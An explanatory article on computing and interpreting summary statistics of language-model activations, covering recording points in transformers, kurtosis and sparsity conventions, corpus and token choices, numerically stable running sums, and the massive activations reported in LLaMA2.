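# Summary statistics of neural-network activations: how to compute mean, sparsity, shape and effective rank, and what they show

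## Components, activations and distributions over tokens

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and, after each token, assigns a probability to every token that might come next. To do this, it computes many intermediate values, called activations. Researchers record activations over a body of text and calculate summary statistics: the mean and variance, how often a value is large, the shape of the distribution, and roughly how many independent directions a set of values occupies. These statistics are easy to compute because they require little beyond running the model and saving the values. People use them to compress models, to detect unstable training runs, and in interpretability, the study of how a network arrives at its outputs.

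The smallest case is a single neuron, a unit that produces one number on each token. Suppose a neuron produces −0.4, −0.2, −0.5, 2.9, −0.3 and −0.3 on the six tokens of "Rain fell in Lisbon on Tuesday". Its mean is 0.2, although five of the six values are negative. It exceeds zero only on "Lisbon", so its firing fraction at a threshold of zero is 1/6, or about 0.17. Six tokens are far too few to tell whether the neuron responds to place names, surnames, or whatever follows the word "in".

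If we record three more neurons from the same layer, we get a table with a row for each token and a column for each neuron. All the numbers are invented.

| Token | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | −0.4 | 0.3 | 9.1 | −0.2 |
| fell | −0.2 | −0.6 | 8.8 | 0.5 |
| in | −0.5 | 0.2 | 9.0 | 0.1 |
| Lisbon | 2.9 | −0.1 | 9.2 | −0.4 |
| on | −0.3 | 0.4 | 8.9 | 0.3 |
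| Tuesday | −0.3 | −0.2 | 9.0 | −0.3 |

Real tables have the same form but are much larger. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) uses a matrix of n tokens by d coordinates, where n is 10 million and d is 4,096 for the model Llama-3.1-8B. Each row is the activation vector for one token. Each column holds the values of one coordinate over the corpus, which is the stated set of texts used for the recording. A component is any part of a network whose output someone records. The meaning of a column depends on the component, so a column need not be a neuron.

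### Recording points in a transformer

Most language models are transformers, stacks of similar blocks that each contain an attention layer followed by a feed-forward layer (often called an MLP, or multi-layer perceptron). *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the architecture in a way that makes it easy to see where activations can be recorded. The model first looks up a vector for each token, called the embedding. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream, a running sum kept separately for each token. Every layer reads the stream and adds its output back, so at any depth the stream equals the embedding plus the outputs of all earlier layers. A last matrix turns the final state of the stream into scores for the next token.

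Attention moves information between tokens. An attention layer contains several heads, and each head multiplies the stream at every token by a matrix to get a value vector. The head then takes a weighted average of the value vectors at the current and earlier tokens to get its result vector. It multiplies the result vector by an output matrix to get its output, which is added to the stream. Both the result vector and the output can be recorded, but they differ in size. The result vector often has 64 or 128 coordinates, while the output has as many as the stream.

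The heads act independently, and their outputs are summed. Most code stacks the result vectors of all heads side by side and multiplies once by the output matrix, so "attention output" can mean either the stacked vector before that multiplication or the sum after it. The choice affects the effective rank (a soft count of the directions that carry variance). Wang and colleagues found that the output matrix maps the stacked vector into fewer directions. The sum has an effective rank of about 60% of its width, compared with about 90% for feed-forward outputs and the residual stream.

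Neurons belong to the feed-forward layer. In its plain form, which Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, set out, the layer computes

W_out σ(W_in x + b_in) + b_out,

where x is the stream after normalisation and σ is a nonlinear function that acts on each coordinate separately. Each neuron has a row of W_in, which determines the inputs that drive it up, and a column of W_out, which is the vector it adds to the stream in proportion to its activation. One can record before σ or after it. If σ is ReLU, which passes positive numbers through and turns negative ones into zero, the Lisbon neuron's mean rises from 0.2 before the nonlinearity to 0.48 after it, and five exact zeros appear. GELU, the smooth relative of ReLU in GPT-2, would leave small negative numbers where ReLU leaves zeros.

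Most current models use a gated form instead, most commonly SwiGLU. *Prox* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives Qwen3, Llama-3 and Mistral as examples. Each gated neuron has two input vectors. One gives the up-projection, a linear function of x. The other gives the gate, which then passes through SiLU (z times the sigmoid of z, another smooth relative of ReLU). The neuron's activation is the product of the up-projection and the SiLU output. A gated neuron therefore yields four numbers on each token: the up-projection, the gate before SiLU, the gate after SiLU, and the activation. These have no standard names. *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues, 2025) uses one set of names, and *GLUScope* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2026), a tool for inspecting gated neurons, uses another, taken largely from the TransformerLens software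 library.

| Quantity | Liu and colleagues | Szatkowski and colleagues | Gerstner and Schütze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate before SiLU | no name | no name | hook_pre |
| Gate after SiLU | h | gate | swish |
| Up-projection | u | up-projection | hook_pre_linear |
| Product | s | intermediate | hook_post |

The name hook_pre is a trap for anyone used to plain neurons, since it covers only one of the two branches.

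Both branches can take either sign, so a gated neuron's activation can be positive because both are positive or because both are negative. Gerstner and Schütze describe a neuron in the last layer of OLMo-7B whose output vector points towards the token "again" and whose two input vectors point away from it. When the stream already points towards "again", both branches tend to be negative. SiLU then shrinks the gate to a small negative number, so the product is a small positive number that pushes the stream further towards "again". These small activations are the neuron's most interpretable ones, but a record of its largest positive activations would have missed them, because activations are much larger when both branches are positive. In mixture-of-experts models, each token passes through only a few of many feed-forward blocks, so a given neuron may have no value on most tokens. GLUScope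 does not work directly on such models.

The distribution of activations also depends on where they are recorded. In Llama-3-8B, according to *Training-Free Activation Sparsity in Large Language Models* (2024), the vectors that enter the attention and feed-forward layers look roughly Gaussian, while the vectors inside those layers look Laplacian, with a sharper peak at zero and heavier tails. Liu and colleagues saw the same contrast in Qwen3-8B between the feed-forward input and the product of gate and up-projection. *Expected Attention* (2025) finds that queries, the vectors from which a head computes its attention weights, are close to Gaussian apart from a few heavy-tailed outliers. Exact zeros are rare in gated models, according to Szatkowski and colleagues, but some recent models still have them. For example, Nemotron-H-8B uses a squared ReLU, and *BitSparse* (2026) reports about 93%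 zeros in that model's feed-forward layers.

### Down a column or across a row

Histograms like these generally pool values across all of a layer's coordinates and all tokens. A pooled histogram can look Laplacian even if no single coordinate does, because a mixture of many Gaussian coordinates with suitably different variances also has a sharp peak and heavy tails. So the pooled shape is weak evidence about the distribution of any one neuron's activations.

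It is cleaner to measure either how one coordinate varies over tokens, down a column of the table, or how the coordinates differ on one token, along a row. The two can give very different results. In the small table, neuron 3 is far above its neighbours in every row, but its own values stay close to 9. Kurtosis measures heavy tails and equals 3 for a Gaussian. In a layer with thousands of neurons, one like neuron 3 would push the kurtosis across coordinates far above 3 on every token, while its own kurtosis over tokens would be unremarkable. Neuron 1 looks ordinary in five of the six rows, but its distribution over tokens is heavy-tailed.

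Papers use "kurtosis" for a statistic over tokens, for one over components, and for other quantities too. Gurnee and colleagues compute it for one neuron over 100 million tokens. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, compute it across the coordinates of the residual stream on one token and then average over tokens. *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Neural Network Training* (2024) first takes each neuron's root-mean-square activation over the inputs, then computes the kurtosis of those d numbers, which lies between 1 and d. *Towards Fully FP8 GEMM LLM Training at Scale* (2025) computes it across a vector's elements without subtracting the mean, so the result can differ from the textbook kurtosis of the same vector. A reported kurtosis of 50 is almost impossible to interpret unless the paper states the axis and the formula.

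Sparsity has the same two meanings, and neuroscience has a name for each. *Deep Learning Predicts Correlation between a Functional Signature of Higher Visual Areas* separates the lifetime sparseness of one unit, over 2,000 images, from the population sparseness of a whole layer on one image. *Bidirectional generative adversarial representation learning for natural stimulus synthesis* computes both with the same formula. In language models, Liu and colleagues report a population measure, the share of a layer's channels that their method skips on a given token. Gurnee and colleagues report a lifetime measure, the fraction of a neuron's activations above zero. They call it "activation sparsity", although it rises as the neuron becomes more active. "Firing fraction" would be a less confusing name, with "sparsity" kept for one minus that fraction.

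### Privileged bases

Summarizing a column makes sense only if the column means something, which is plausible for a neuron. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, call a basis privileged when something about the network makes its coordinate axes special. A nonlinearity that acts on each coordinate separately has this effect. The residual stream has no such nonlinearity, since layers interact with it only through matrix multiplication and addition. One could rotate the stream, adjust every matrix that touches it to match, and get the same outputs from the model, even though every coordinate of the stream would change.

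An example with two coordinates shows how rotation affects the statistics. Of ten tokens, one has activation (4, 0), one has (0, 4) and eight have (0, 0). A rotation by 45 degrees turns (4, 0) into (2.83, 2.83) and (0, 4) into (−2.83, 2.83), and leaves (0, 0) unchanged.

| Statistic | Before rotation | After rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Means of the two coordinates | 0.40 and 0.40 | 0 and 0.57 |
| Sparsity (threshold 0.5 on the absolute value) | 0.9 and 0.9 | 0.8 and 0.8 |
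| Kurtosis | 8.1 and 8.1 | 5.0 and 3.25 |
| Covariance eigenvalues | 1.60 and 1.28 | 1.60 and 1.28 |

The eigenvalues are the variances along the directions in which the points spread most and least. Rotation does not change them, or an effective rank that depends only on them. But Elhage and colleagues note that where only linear operations surround a representation, any invertible matrix can take the place of the rotation, including one that stretches some directions and shrinks others, which would change the eigenvalues. This applies to a head's result vector, because the head's value and output matrices could absorb the stretch between them without changing what the head adds to the stream.

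Elhage et al. (2022) listed the residual stream among the representations without a privileged basis. The architecture doesn't favor any basis, but the residual streams of trained models turned out to have a privileged one.

In a model with 200 million parameters and a residual stream of 1,280 coordinates, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah found that 20 to 60 coordinates in a typical layer reached absolute values above 6. The kurtosis across coordinates was far above the 3 expected from arbitrary axes, but fell to almost exactly 3 after a random rotation of the same activations. Rotating the weights barely changed the model's loss, so the computation does not depend on the axes, even though training had concentrated large values on a few of them. They mainly suspect the Adam optimiser, which rescales the update to each parameter separately, but did not claim to have proved it. A follow-up on the forum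 LessWrong, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, explains why. When the parameter space is rotated before training and rotated back afterwards, plain stochastic gradient descent arrives at the same model as it would without the rotation, but Adam arrives at a different one. A coordinate with unusually large values may therefore be a by-product of training.

### Learned features

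Even in a privileged basis, many neurons respond to several unrelated properties of the text. One explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions.

Researchers use sparse autoencoders to try to recover those directions. A sparse autoencoder is a small separate network trained on recorded activations. Its encoder turns an activation vector into a longer vector whose entries are mostly zero, and its decoder rebuilds the original from that longer vector. In Wang and colleagues' version, the encoder keeps only the k largest entries on each token, and training minimises the squared error of the reconstruction. Each entry of the long vector is a learned feature. A feature has a value on every token, so it can fill a column of the table as a neuron does, but its statistics partly reflect the autoencoder's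 design. With h features and k non-zero entries per token, the average firing fraction is k/h whatever the text. Some features are dead, which Wang and colleagues define as never activating over 10 million tokens.

### Three kinds of claim

We can make three kinds of claim about the OLMo neuron whose output vector points towards "again". The claim that both branches are often negative and the activation is small and positive on tokens such as "once" describes how the neuron's values are distributed. The claim that setting the activation to zero on those tokens lowers the probability of "again" describes the effect of changing the neuron, and only an experiment can support it. The claim that the neuron strengthens a prediction of "again" that the rest of the model has already made describes what it computes. Gerstner and Schütze base roughly this last claim on the weights and text examples,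 which are reasonable evidence but not an intervention.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, sort claims on a similar ladder, taken from Judea Pearl: associations in observed data, effects of interventions, and counterfactuals about a particular input. Their running example is a model's refusal of harmful requests. If a layer's activations predict refusal, one can decode refusal from that layer, but the layer may not produce the refusal, since something earlier may drive both. If replacing the activations changes the refusal rate, intervening there has an effect on the tested prompts, but this may not be the main mechanism, and the effect may not carry over to new jailbreaks. Similarly, when a sparse autoencoder reconstructs activations well, this shows that its features form a workable basis, but not that they are the only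 one.

The top rung of that ladder concerns what would have happened on one prompt if an activation had been different. This is narrower than the question of what a component computes, which also covers where its input comes from and what later layers do with its output. Researchers often skip these distinctions. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, audited ten interpretability papers and found none with a dedicated section on the assumptions needed to draw a causal conclusion from its evidence. They picked the ten deliberately, so the result can't be generalized to the whole field, but a further audit of 30 papers with two human coders pointed in the same direction. Means, firing fractions, kurtoses and effective ranks all belong on the bottom rung, no matter how many tokens they are computed over.

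## Choosing the corpus and collecting the activations

Even a purely descriptive statistic depends on the text the model is run on. A neuron has one firing fraction on Wikipedia and another on computer code, and neither is more correct than the other. So before running the model, one has to choose which text to use, which tokens to leave out, and what to store from the recorded activations.

### Fixing the text and the tokens

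A report should give the corpus's name, version and split. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) selects neurons using the Wikipedia snapshot of November 2023 and tests them on text from the snapshot of June 2023, so "Wikipedia" alone would not identify either dataset. When a corpus combines several sources, their proportions matter as much as the corpus's name. SlimPajama, which Wang and colleagues use, mixes web text, GitHub code, scientific papers and other sources.

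The next step is to sample documents at random and decide how much of each to use. Wang and colleagues cut each document to 1,024 tokens when they collect activations for training sparse autoencoders. A 100,000-token book then counts no more than a long news article, and only its opening pages are used. Splitting the book into 1,024-token pieces would keep all of it, but give it about 98 times the weight of the article. Both choices are defensible, but they produce different corpora.

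Context length, the number of tokens the model processes at once, also affects the statistics. Gurnee and colleagues studied GPT-2 neurons using 512-token contexts, although the models accept 1,024 tokens. They found neurons, mostly in the first three layers, whose activation depends on the token's position in the context. For such a neuron, an average over 512-token contexts leaves out its activations at positions 513 to 1,024.

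The first token of each context needs separate handling because its activations can be enormous. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, found values above 2,600 in the residual stream of LLaMA2-7B, where the median magnitude was 0.2. A few such values can dominate a variance. They occur at the first token and at the first full stop or newline, so dropping only the special marker that opens a sequence would leave some of them in. Gurnee and colleagues excluded newlines, padding and the opening marker when they computed correlations between neurons, and presumably did the same for means and kurtoses.

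Excluding first tokens can also hide neuron activity. The same team counted 105 neurons that respond to the opening marker, and these could look almost inactive in a corpus without it, so the statistics are worth computing both with and without first tokens. Padding, the filler that brings short texts in a batch to a common length, should always be excluded. If a neuron fires on 10% of real tokens and never on padding, its firing fraction would be 7% in a table that is 30% padding.

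Wang and colleagues also dropped any vector whose norm (its length) lay more than five standard deviations from the mean, because in rare cases outliers had inflated the variance along some directions. Whether this removes first tokens depends on how common they are. If a share p of the vectors have the same huge norm and the other norms are negligible, the huge norms lie √((1 − p)/p) standard deviations above the mean. That is about 32 for the first tokens of 1,024-token contexts, which the rule would remove, but only about 4.4 for those of 20-token texts, which it would keep. The effects of a rule based on tokens rather than norms are easier to predict and reproduce.

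### Computing the statistics in one pass

Saving every activation is rarely practical. Gurnee and colleagues estimated that saving them for two models over 100 million tokens would take 36 petabytes. This looks too high, because GPT-2 medium has 98,304 neurons, and at four bytes per value two models of that size would need about 79 terabytes. That is still too much for most groups, and Gurnee and colleagues kept running sums instead.

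For a single coordinate, three running numbers are enough to get the mean and variance: the count n, the mean m, and the sum of squared deviations M. All three start at zero. For each new value x, Welford's algorithm makes these updates in order:

n ← n + 1

δ ← x − m

m ← m + δ/n

M ← M + δ(x − m)

The last line uses the new m. At the end, the variance is M/n. For the neuron that fired on "Lisbon", the first three values (−0.4, −0.2 and −0.5) give m = −0.367 and M = 0.047. The fourth value, 2.9, gives δ = 3.267, which raises m to 0.45 and M to 0.047 + 3.267 × 2.45 = 8.05. The last two tokens bring m to 0.2 and M to 8.8, so the variance is 8.8/6 = 1.47.

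If two machines process batches A and B separately, their results can be merged exactly. For each batch, n is the number of values, m is their mean and M is the sum of their squared deviations from m. With δ = m_B − m_A and n = n_A + n_B, the combined mean is m_A + δn_B/n and the combined M is M_A + M_B + δ²n_A n_B/n.

A more obvious way to compute the variance is to add up x and x², then subtract the squared mean from the mean square. Gurnee and colleagues used a formula of this kind. It is algebraically identical and usually fine in high precision, but models often run in 16-bit formats. Wang and colleagues give the resolution of one of these, bfloat16, as 0.01, or roughly two decimal digits.

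The neuron whose six values stayed near 9 has a mean square of 81.0167 and a squared mean of 81, so its variance is 0.0167. Between 64 and 128, bfloat16 can represent only multiples of 0.5, and float16, the other common 16-bit format, can represent only multiples of 0.0625. Both round 81.0167 to 81, so the computed variance is zero. With other values, rounding can make it negative.

Running sums can also stop growing because of rounding. In bfloat16, 256 + 1 rounds back to 256. Even in float32, a total that goes up by one at a time stops at 16,777,216, well short of 100 million. Float16 can also overflow. Its largest value is 65,504, so squaring any activation with a magnitude of 256 or more gives infinity, and the massive activations in LLaMA2-7B are about ten times that threshold.

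Welford's update avoids subtracting two large, nearly equal numbers, but it doesn't help if the running mean m is stored in only 16 bits, because δ/n soon becomes too small to change it. The safe practice is to convert each value to 64 bits before doing any arithmetic and to keep the running totals in 64 bits. This can't restore detail that the model's arithmetic has rounded away.

The same update works for vectors, with M as a d by d matrix, and it gives the covariance needed to compute effective rank. At d = 4,096, M takes 134 megabytes in 64-bit precision, whereas storing ten million vectors in 16-bit precision would take about 82 gigabytes.

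Means and covariances don't determine a firing fraction or the shape of a distribution. For firing fractions, one can count the tokens above thresholds chosen in advance. A histogram leaves more choices for later, but one still has to choose its range in advance. The language-neuron study uses 400 bins, from three standard deviations below the neuron's mean to three above. This range would be poor for a very sparse neuron. If a neuron is zero on 999 tokens in 1,000 and takes one positive value on the rest, that value lies about 32 standard deviations above the mean, beyond the last bin. Bins that widen away from zero, with a catch-all bin at each end, would handle both sparse neurons and ordinary ones.

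Saving a random subsample of the activations lets researchers later compute statistics they had not planned. Reservoir sampling draws the subsample in a single pass. It keeps the first k tokens, and then the i-th token replaces a randomly chosen member of the sample with probability k/i. Each saved row should include its document's identifier and the token's position, since tokens from one document are correlated and a later stability check must resample by document. A subsample may contain too few examples of rare events. With 100,000 tokens, it contains about 100 firings of a neuron that fires on 0.1% of tokens, but only about one if the rate is 0.001%.

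### One neuron, several firing fractions

*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) describes single neurons in the Pythia language models that are active mainly on French text. Suppose one of these neurons fires on 20% of French tokens and 0.1% of all others (the numbers are invented). If French makes up a share w of the corpus, the neuron fires on a fraction 0.2w + 0.001(1 − w) of all tokens.

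| French share of corpus | Firing fraction | Share of firings that are on French tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.1% | 0% |
| 1% | 0.3% | 67% |
| 10% | 2.1% | 96% |
| 50% | 10% | 99.5% |

The model is the same in every row. When 1% of the corpus is French, the neuron seems rarely active, and a third of its firings are on non-French text. When half the corpus is French, it seems to fire often and almost only on French. The corpus can also change which of two neurons is more active. A neuron that fires on 1% of tokens in any language would be more active than the French neuron in the second row and a tenth as active in the last.

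Keeping separate running totals for each language or source, and publishing them with each one's share of the corpus, lets anyone work out the mean, variance or firing fraction for a different mixture of the same parts. This doesn't work for medians, and it works for effective ranks only if the covariance matrices are available too. The rates for each part also depend on which texts it contains. The French neuron that Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues studied also fires on French names in text in other languages, so its rate on non-French text would presumably be higher for reports on the Tour de France than for tax law.

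*Linguistic Neuron Overlap Patterns to Facilitate Cross-lingual Transfer on Low-resource Languages* (2025) reports that neurons in LLaMA 3 activate most often on low-resource languages of the Uralic family and least often on Indo-European ones. The paper attributes this to the model's difficulty with low-resource languages, but that explanation is only a hypothesis.

Wang and colleagues report that, in a middle layer of Qwen3-8B, the residual stream has an effective rank of 3,140 on a broad Chinese corpus and 2,000 on GitHub code, while the attention output hardly changes (2,356 and 2,410). So one can't predict how much a given component will depend on the corpus. Repeated sampling from one corpus doesn't reveal this dependence. When the same team drew five samples of 10 million tokens for an attention output in Llama-3.1-8B, the effective rank averaged 2,523 with a standard deviation of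 only 0.4.

### How much text is enough

The number of tokens to collect depends on how rare the event of interest is. The three studies below used very different sample sizes, and the last column gives the expected number of occurrences of an event that happens on one token in a million.

| Study | Text | Tokens | One-in-a-million events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gurnee and colleagues, on GPT-2 neurons | The Pile, test set, 512-token contexts | 100 million | 100 |
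| Wang and colleagues | Mainly SlimPajama | 10 million | 10 |
| Sun and colleagues | RedPajama, 100 sequences of 4,096 tokens | 409,600 | 0.4 |

With 100 million tokens, the estimate of a one-in-a-million firing fraction has a random error of about 10% if the firings are independent. They won't be, so the true error is larger. A sample of this size is a reasonable basis for comparing the shapes of many neurons' distributions. Pooled running sums can't be split by language or source afterwards, so anyone who wants that breakdown has to plan for it.

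The sample has ten million vectors, about 2,400 for each of Llama's 4,096 coordinates, which explains why the effective rank is so stable. But it excludes vectors with extreme norms, so we can't use it to measure how large or frequent those norms are.

The smallest sample, 100 sequences, suits its purpose. Massive activations occur at the start of every sequence, so the sample gives 100 observations. These are enough to show that the largest value in LLaMA2-7B, which averages 2,557 with a standard deviation of 141, is roughly constant. The same sample would be poor for measuring the firing fraction of a neuron that responds to Portuguese cities, because one travel article could determine the result.

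Maxima are the least stable statistics. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues examined a neuron in the smallest Pythia model over 300 million tokens and found that it fired on many unrelated word sequences. But over 10 billion tokens from another split of the same corpus, 16 of its 20 strongest activations fell on the letters "he" in German words beginning with "Schönhe". They warn that random samples and summary statistics will probably miss sufficiently rare features. For the French neuron, they suggest looking at the strongest activations in text expected to contain little French.

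### The same neuron on different corpora

People often name a neuron after the few inputs that activate it most. Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) showed in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* that this can be misleading, because a neuron's apparent meaning can depend on the corpus. They ran sentences from four corpora through BERT, an older language model, and asked annotators to look for patterns in the sentences with the highest values on a given coordinate of the final layer. Coordinate 221 seemed to have one clear meaning on Quora questions, another on Wikipedia and a third on text from books. Across the four corpora, annotators found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per coordinate.

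They then repeated the exercise with random directions, which they had little reason to expect would mean anything. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that annotators found patterns in 80% of the top-activating sets for 25 coordinates, in 82% for 33 random directions, and in 14% of 29 sets of randomly chosen sentences. The samples are small and the original paper gives no confidence intervals, but the gap between 14% and 80% is wide. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to the geometry of BERT's embedding space and partly to common corpora covering only narrow slices of possible English sentences. Roughly, sentences that lie close together in that space tend to resemble each other, so the extreme end of almost any direction looks coherent within one corpus.

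The BERT study examined top-activating sentences rather than means or firing fractions, though narrow corpora affect those as well. It also used coordinates of a final-layer embedding, and there is less reason to expect these to be individually meaningful than neurons behind a nonlinearity. Gurnee and colleagues found that some GPT-2 neurons clearly differ from random directions. They measured each neuron's correlation with its most similar counterpart in other training runs, then compared it with the correlation for randomly rotated layers. The neuron's correlation was higher by more than 0.5 for 1,253 of 98,304 neurons. The BERT result is therefore not a reason to dismiss every neuron, but a pattern in the top examples is weak evidence on its own.

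More recent work offers several responses. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) recommends choosing the dataset carefully or confirming an explanation on several. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, treat the choice of a concept for a neuron as a statistical estimate, and bound its error. One of their measures is AUROC, the probability that a neuron is more active on a random image containing the concept than on one without it. With n images, a concept present in a share ρ of them, and an allowed failure probability of δ, the error is at most

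√( log(2/δ) / (2ρ(1 − ρ)n) ).

To get the same error bound, a concept present in 0.1% of images needs about 48 times as many images as one present in 5%. Yan and colleagues work with vision models, but rare concepts should also need more examples in text. Their theorem assumes that the images are drawn independently from a single distribution. It therefore covers the error from having too few examples, but not the error from switching between Quora and Wikipedia text, which was the problem with BERT.

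*Position* (2026), which argues that interpretability should study how models develop during training, proposes a more demanding test of whether an explanation predicts behavior on data altered so that the supposed mechanism still applies but competing shortcuts don't. For the French neuron, one might try French text without accents and English text full of words like "café" and "naïve". If the neuron responds to the accents rather than to French, the original corpus could not have revealed it, because the two nearly always occurred together.

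Another follow-up, *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models*, records each neuron's full activation distribution over 100,000 tokens from each of seven languages and measures how far the distributions overlap. Some neurons have clearly separate distributions for English and the other languages even though the English values are negative, so counting positive activations would miss these neurons. The differences also seem to affect the model's predictions. Replacing the activations of the method's English neurons with their average over the other six languages increased the model's loss on English Wikipedia text by 1.47, while neurons chosen by two methods based on firing fractions had no measurable effect on English.

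### What a reader needs to repeat the measurement

- The model's exact release and its tokenizer. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues used an early release of Pythia that its developers later updated, so the same model name can now refer to different weights.
- Any changes to the weights before recording. Centering the output weights, as the GPT-2 study did, leaves the model's predictions alone but shifts the values in the residual stream.
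- The corpus, with its version, split and parts, and each part's share of the tokens.
- How the documents were sampled, with the random seed.
- The context length, what happened to longer documents, and whether an opening marker preceded each context.
- Every exclusion rule and the number of tokens it removed.
- The recording point, including before or after the nonlinearity and, for gated neurons, which of the four quantities.
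- The precision of the model and, separately, of the running totals.
- The number of documents as well as the number of tokens.
- The formula for each statistic, with its axis, thresholds and histogram range.

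## Mean and variance

A component that produces one number per token has activations x₁, …, xₙ over a corpus of n tokens. The mean μ is their sum divided by n. The variance is the average of (xᵢ − μ)², and its square root, the standard deviation, is in the same units as the activations. Some software divides by n − 1 instead of n when computing the variance, which makes no practical difference over millions of tokens.

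A neuron's mean activation μ determines the constant part of its output. On token i, the neuron adds xᵢw to the residual stream, where xᵢ is its activation and w is its output vector. This equals μw + (xᵢ − μ)w. The first term is the same on every token, so subtracting μ from the activation and adding μw to the layer's bias would leave the model's outputs unchanged. The second term varies across tokens, and its average squared length is the variance times the squared length of w. Comparing neurons by variance alone can therefore mislead. For a neuron with variance 0.01 and an output vector of length 10, the average squared length of the second term is 1, while for one with variance 1 and an output vector of length 0.5, it is only 0.25.

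In the small table of invented activations, neuron 3's values all stay close to 9, so it behaves almost like a bias. Its low variance suggests that a constant could replace it, but not that the model would work without it.

For a vector activation, the mean is a vector. The sum of the coordinates' variances is the average squared distance between the activations and their mean.

### One token in 2,048

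The mean and variance are both averages, so a few extreme values can determine them. Suppose a coordinate is 2,500 on the first token of a 2,048-token context, and its values on the other 2,047 tokens are drawn from a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5.

| Statistic | All tokens | Without the first token |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.2 | 0 |
| Variance | 3,050 | 0.25 |
| Standard deviation | 55 | 0.5 |
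| Median | 0 | 0 |
| Interquartile range | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 99th percentile | 1.2 | 1.2 |

The pooled mean is higher than about 99% of the values, and no token has a value near 55. If the variance on ordinary tokens doubled, the pooled variance would rise by less than 0.01%. Changing the context length would affect the pooled variance far more. With the same model and 512-token contexts, first tokens are four times as common and the variance is about 12,200. With 4,096-token contexts, it is about 1,500. Pooled variances for such coordinates would therefore mostly reflect the length of the contexts into which the corpus was split.

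The median and the interquartile range (the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles) are unaffected by the extreme value. Another robust measure of spread is the median absolute deviation, which is the median distance from the median. For Gaussian data, multiplying it by 1.48 gives the standard deviation. But these measures fail for sparse neurons. If a neuron is zero on 99% of tokens, its median, interquartile range and median absolute deviation are all zero, regardless of its values on the remaining 1%. Sparse neurons therefore require percentiles far into the tail, such as the 99th and 99.9th, as well as the minimum and maximum.

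The mean of the residual stream is exactly the embedding's mean plus the means of all the layer outputs. Medians don't add this way, so the mean is still the right statistic for measuring how much constant signal each layer contributes.

A good default is to compute the count, mean and variance separately for first tokens and for all others, and to report the median and a few percentiles alongside. The formula for merging two batches recovers the pooled mean and variance from the separate ones. In the example, the pooled variance is 3,050, of which the spread within the groups contributes only 0.25 and the difference between their means contributes the rest. If a component depends on position more gradually, one can use more groups, such as positions 2 to 16 and 17 to 128. It also helps to list the ten largest magnitudes with their tokens and positions, since extreme values also occur on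 later tokens.

### Massive activations in LLaMA2

The invented coordinate resembles real ones. Sun and colleagues call an activation massive if its magnitude exceeds 100 and is at least roughly 1,000 times the median magnitude in its hidden state (the residual stream after a given layer). In short prompts to LLaMA2-7B, at most four of the about 40,000 values in a hidden state met both criteria.

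All of them fall at coordinates 1415 and 2533 of the first token and the first full stop or newline. They appear in the output of layer 2 and stay nearly constant until layer 30 of 32. In LLaMA2-13B they appear at layer 4, at coordinates 2100 and 4743, and only on the first token, whatever that token is. The three largest magnitudes in one hidden state of the 13B model were 1,264, 781 and 51.

The team's measurements over 100 sequences also cover more ordinary positions in the hidden state. The table gives means and standard deviations.

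| Position, by average magnitude | LLaMA2-7B | LLaMA2-13B |
|---|---|---|
| Largest | 2,556.8 ± 141.0 | −1,277.5 ± 14.6 |
| Second largest | −1,507.0 ± 83.0 | −787.8 ± 8.0 |
| Top 1% | −0.14 ± 0.6 | 0.9 ± 0.7 |
| Median | 0.2 ± 0.3 | −0.3 ± 0.6 |

The standard deviation of the massive activations is only about 5.5% of their mean in the 7B model and 1% in the 13B model, but in absolute terms they vary far more than anything else in the table. They would rank highest by variance and lowest by relative variation, so a claim that a component "barely varies" is ambiguous unless the writer specifies which measure they mean.

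To test whether the values matter, Sun and colleagues changed them at the layer where they first appear, ran the rest of the computation as usual, and measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. A model that always split its probability evenly among five tokens, one of them correct, would have a perplexity of 5.

In LLaMA2-13B, setting the massive activations to zero raised perplexity on WikiText from 4.88 to 5,729 and lowered average accuracy on five question-answering and reasoning tasks from 71.9% to 37.5%. In the 7B model, perplexity became infinite. Zeroing the same number of activations of about median size did no harm. Fixing the massive activations at their average over 100 sequences left perplexity unchanged, at 4.88 in the 13B model and 5.47 in the 7B model.

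A value can be almost the same on every input and still be essential. It carries no information about the text, but later layers depend on it because their weights were trained with it present. A pruning rule that deleted whatever varied least relative to its mean would delete these values first. Nor does a large variation show that the variation matters. Holding the largest value in the 7B model constant removes a variation of 141, hundreds of times the spread of an ordinary coordinate, without changing perplexity.

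Normalisation probably explains much of this. Before each attention or feed-forward layer, these models divide the vector by its root-mean-square, √(Σxᵢ²/d). In LLaMA2-13B, where d is 5,120, values of −1,277.5 and −787.8 alone make this about 21. After the division they become about −61 and −38, and an ordinary value of 0.4 becomes 0.02. Increasing both massive values by 5% would increase the divisor by 5% as well, so the normalised values would barely change. Setting both to zero would shrink the divisor sharply, so the ordinary values would determine the normalised vector, which would then be very different from what later layers normally receive on that token.

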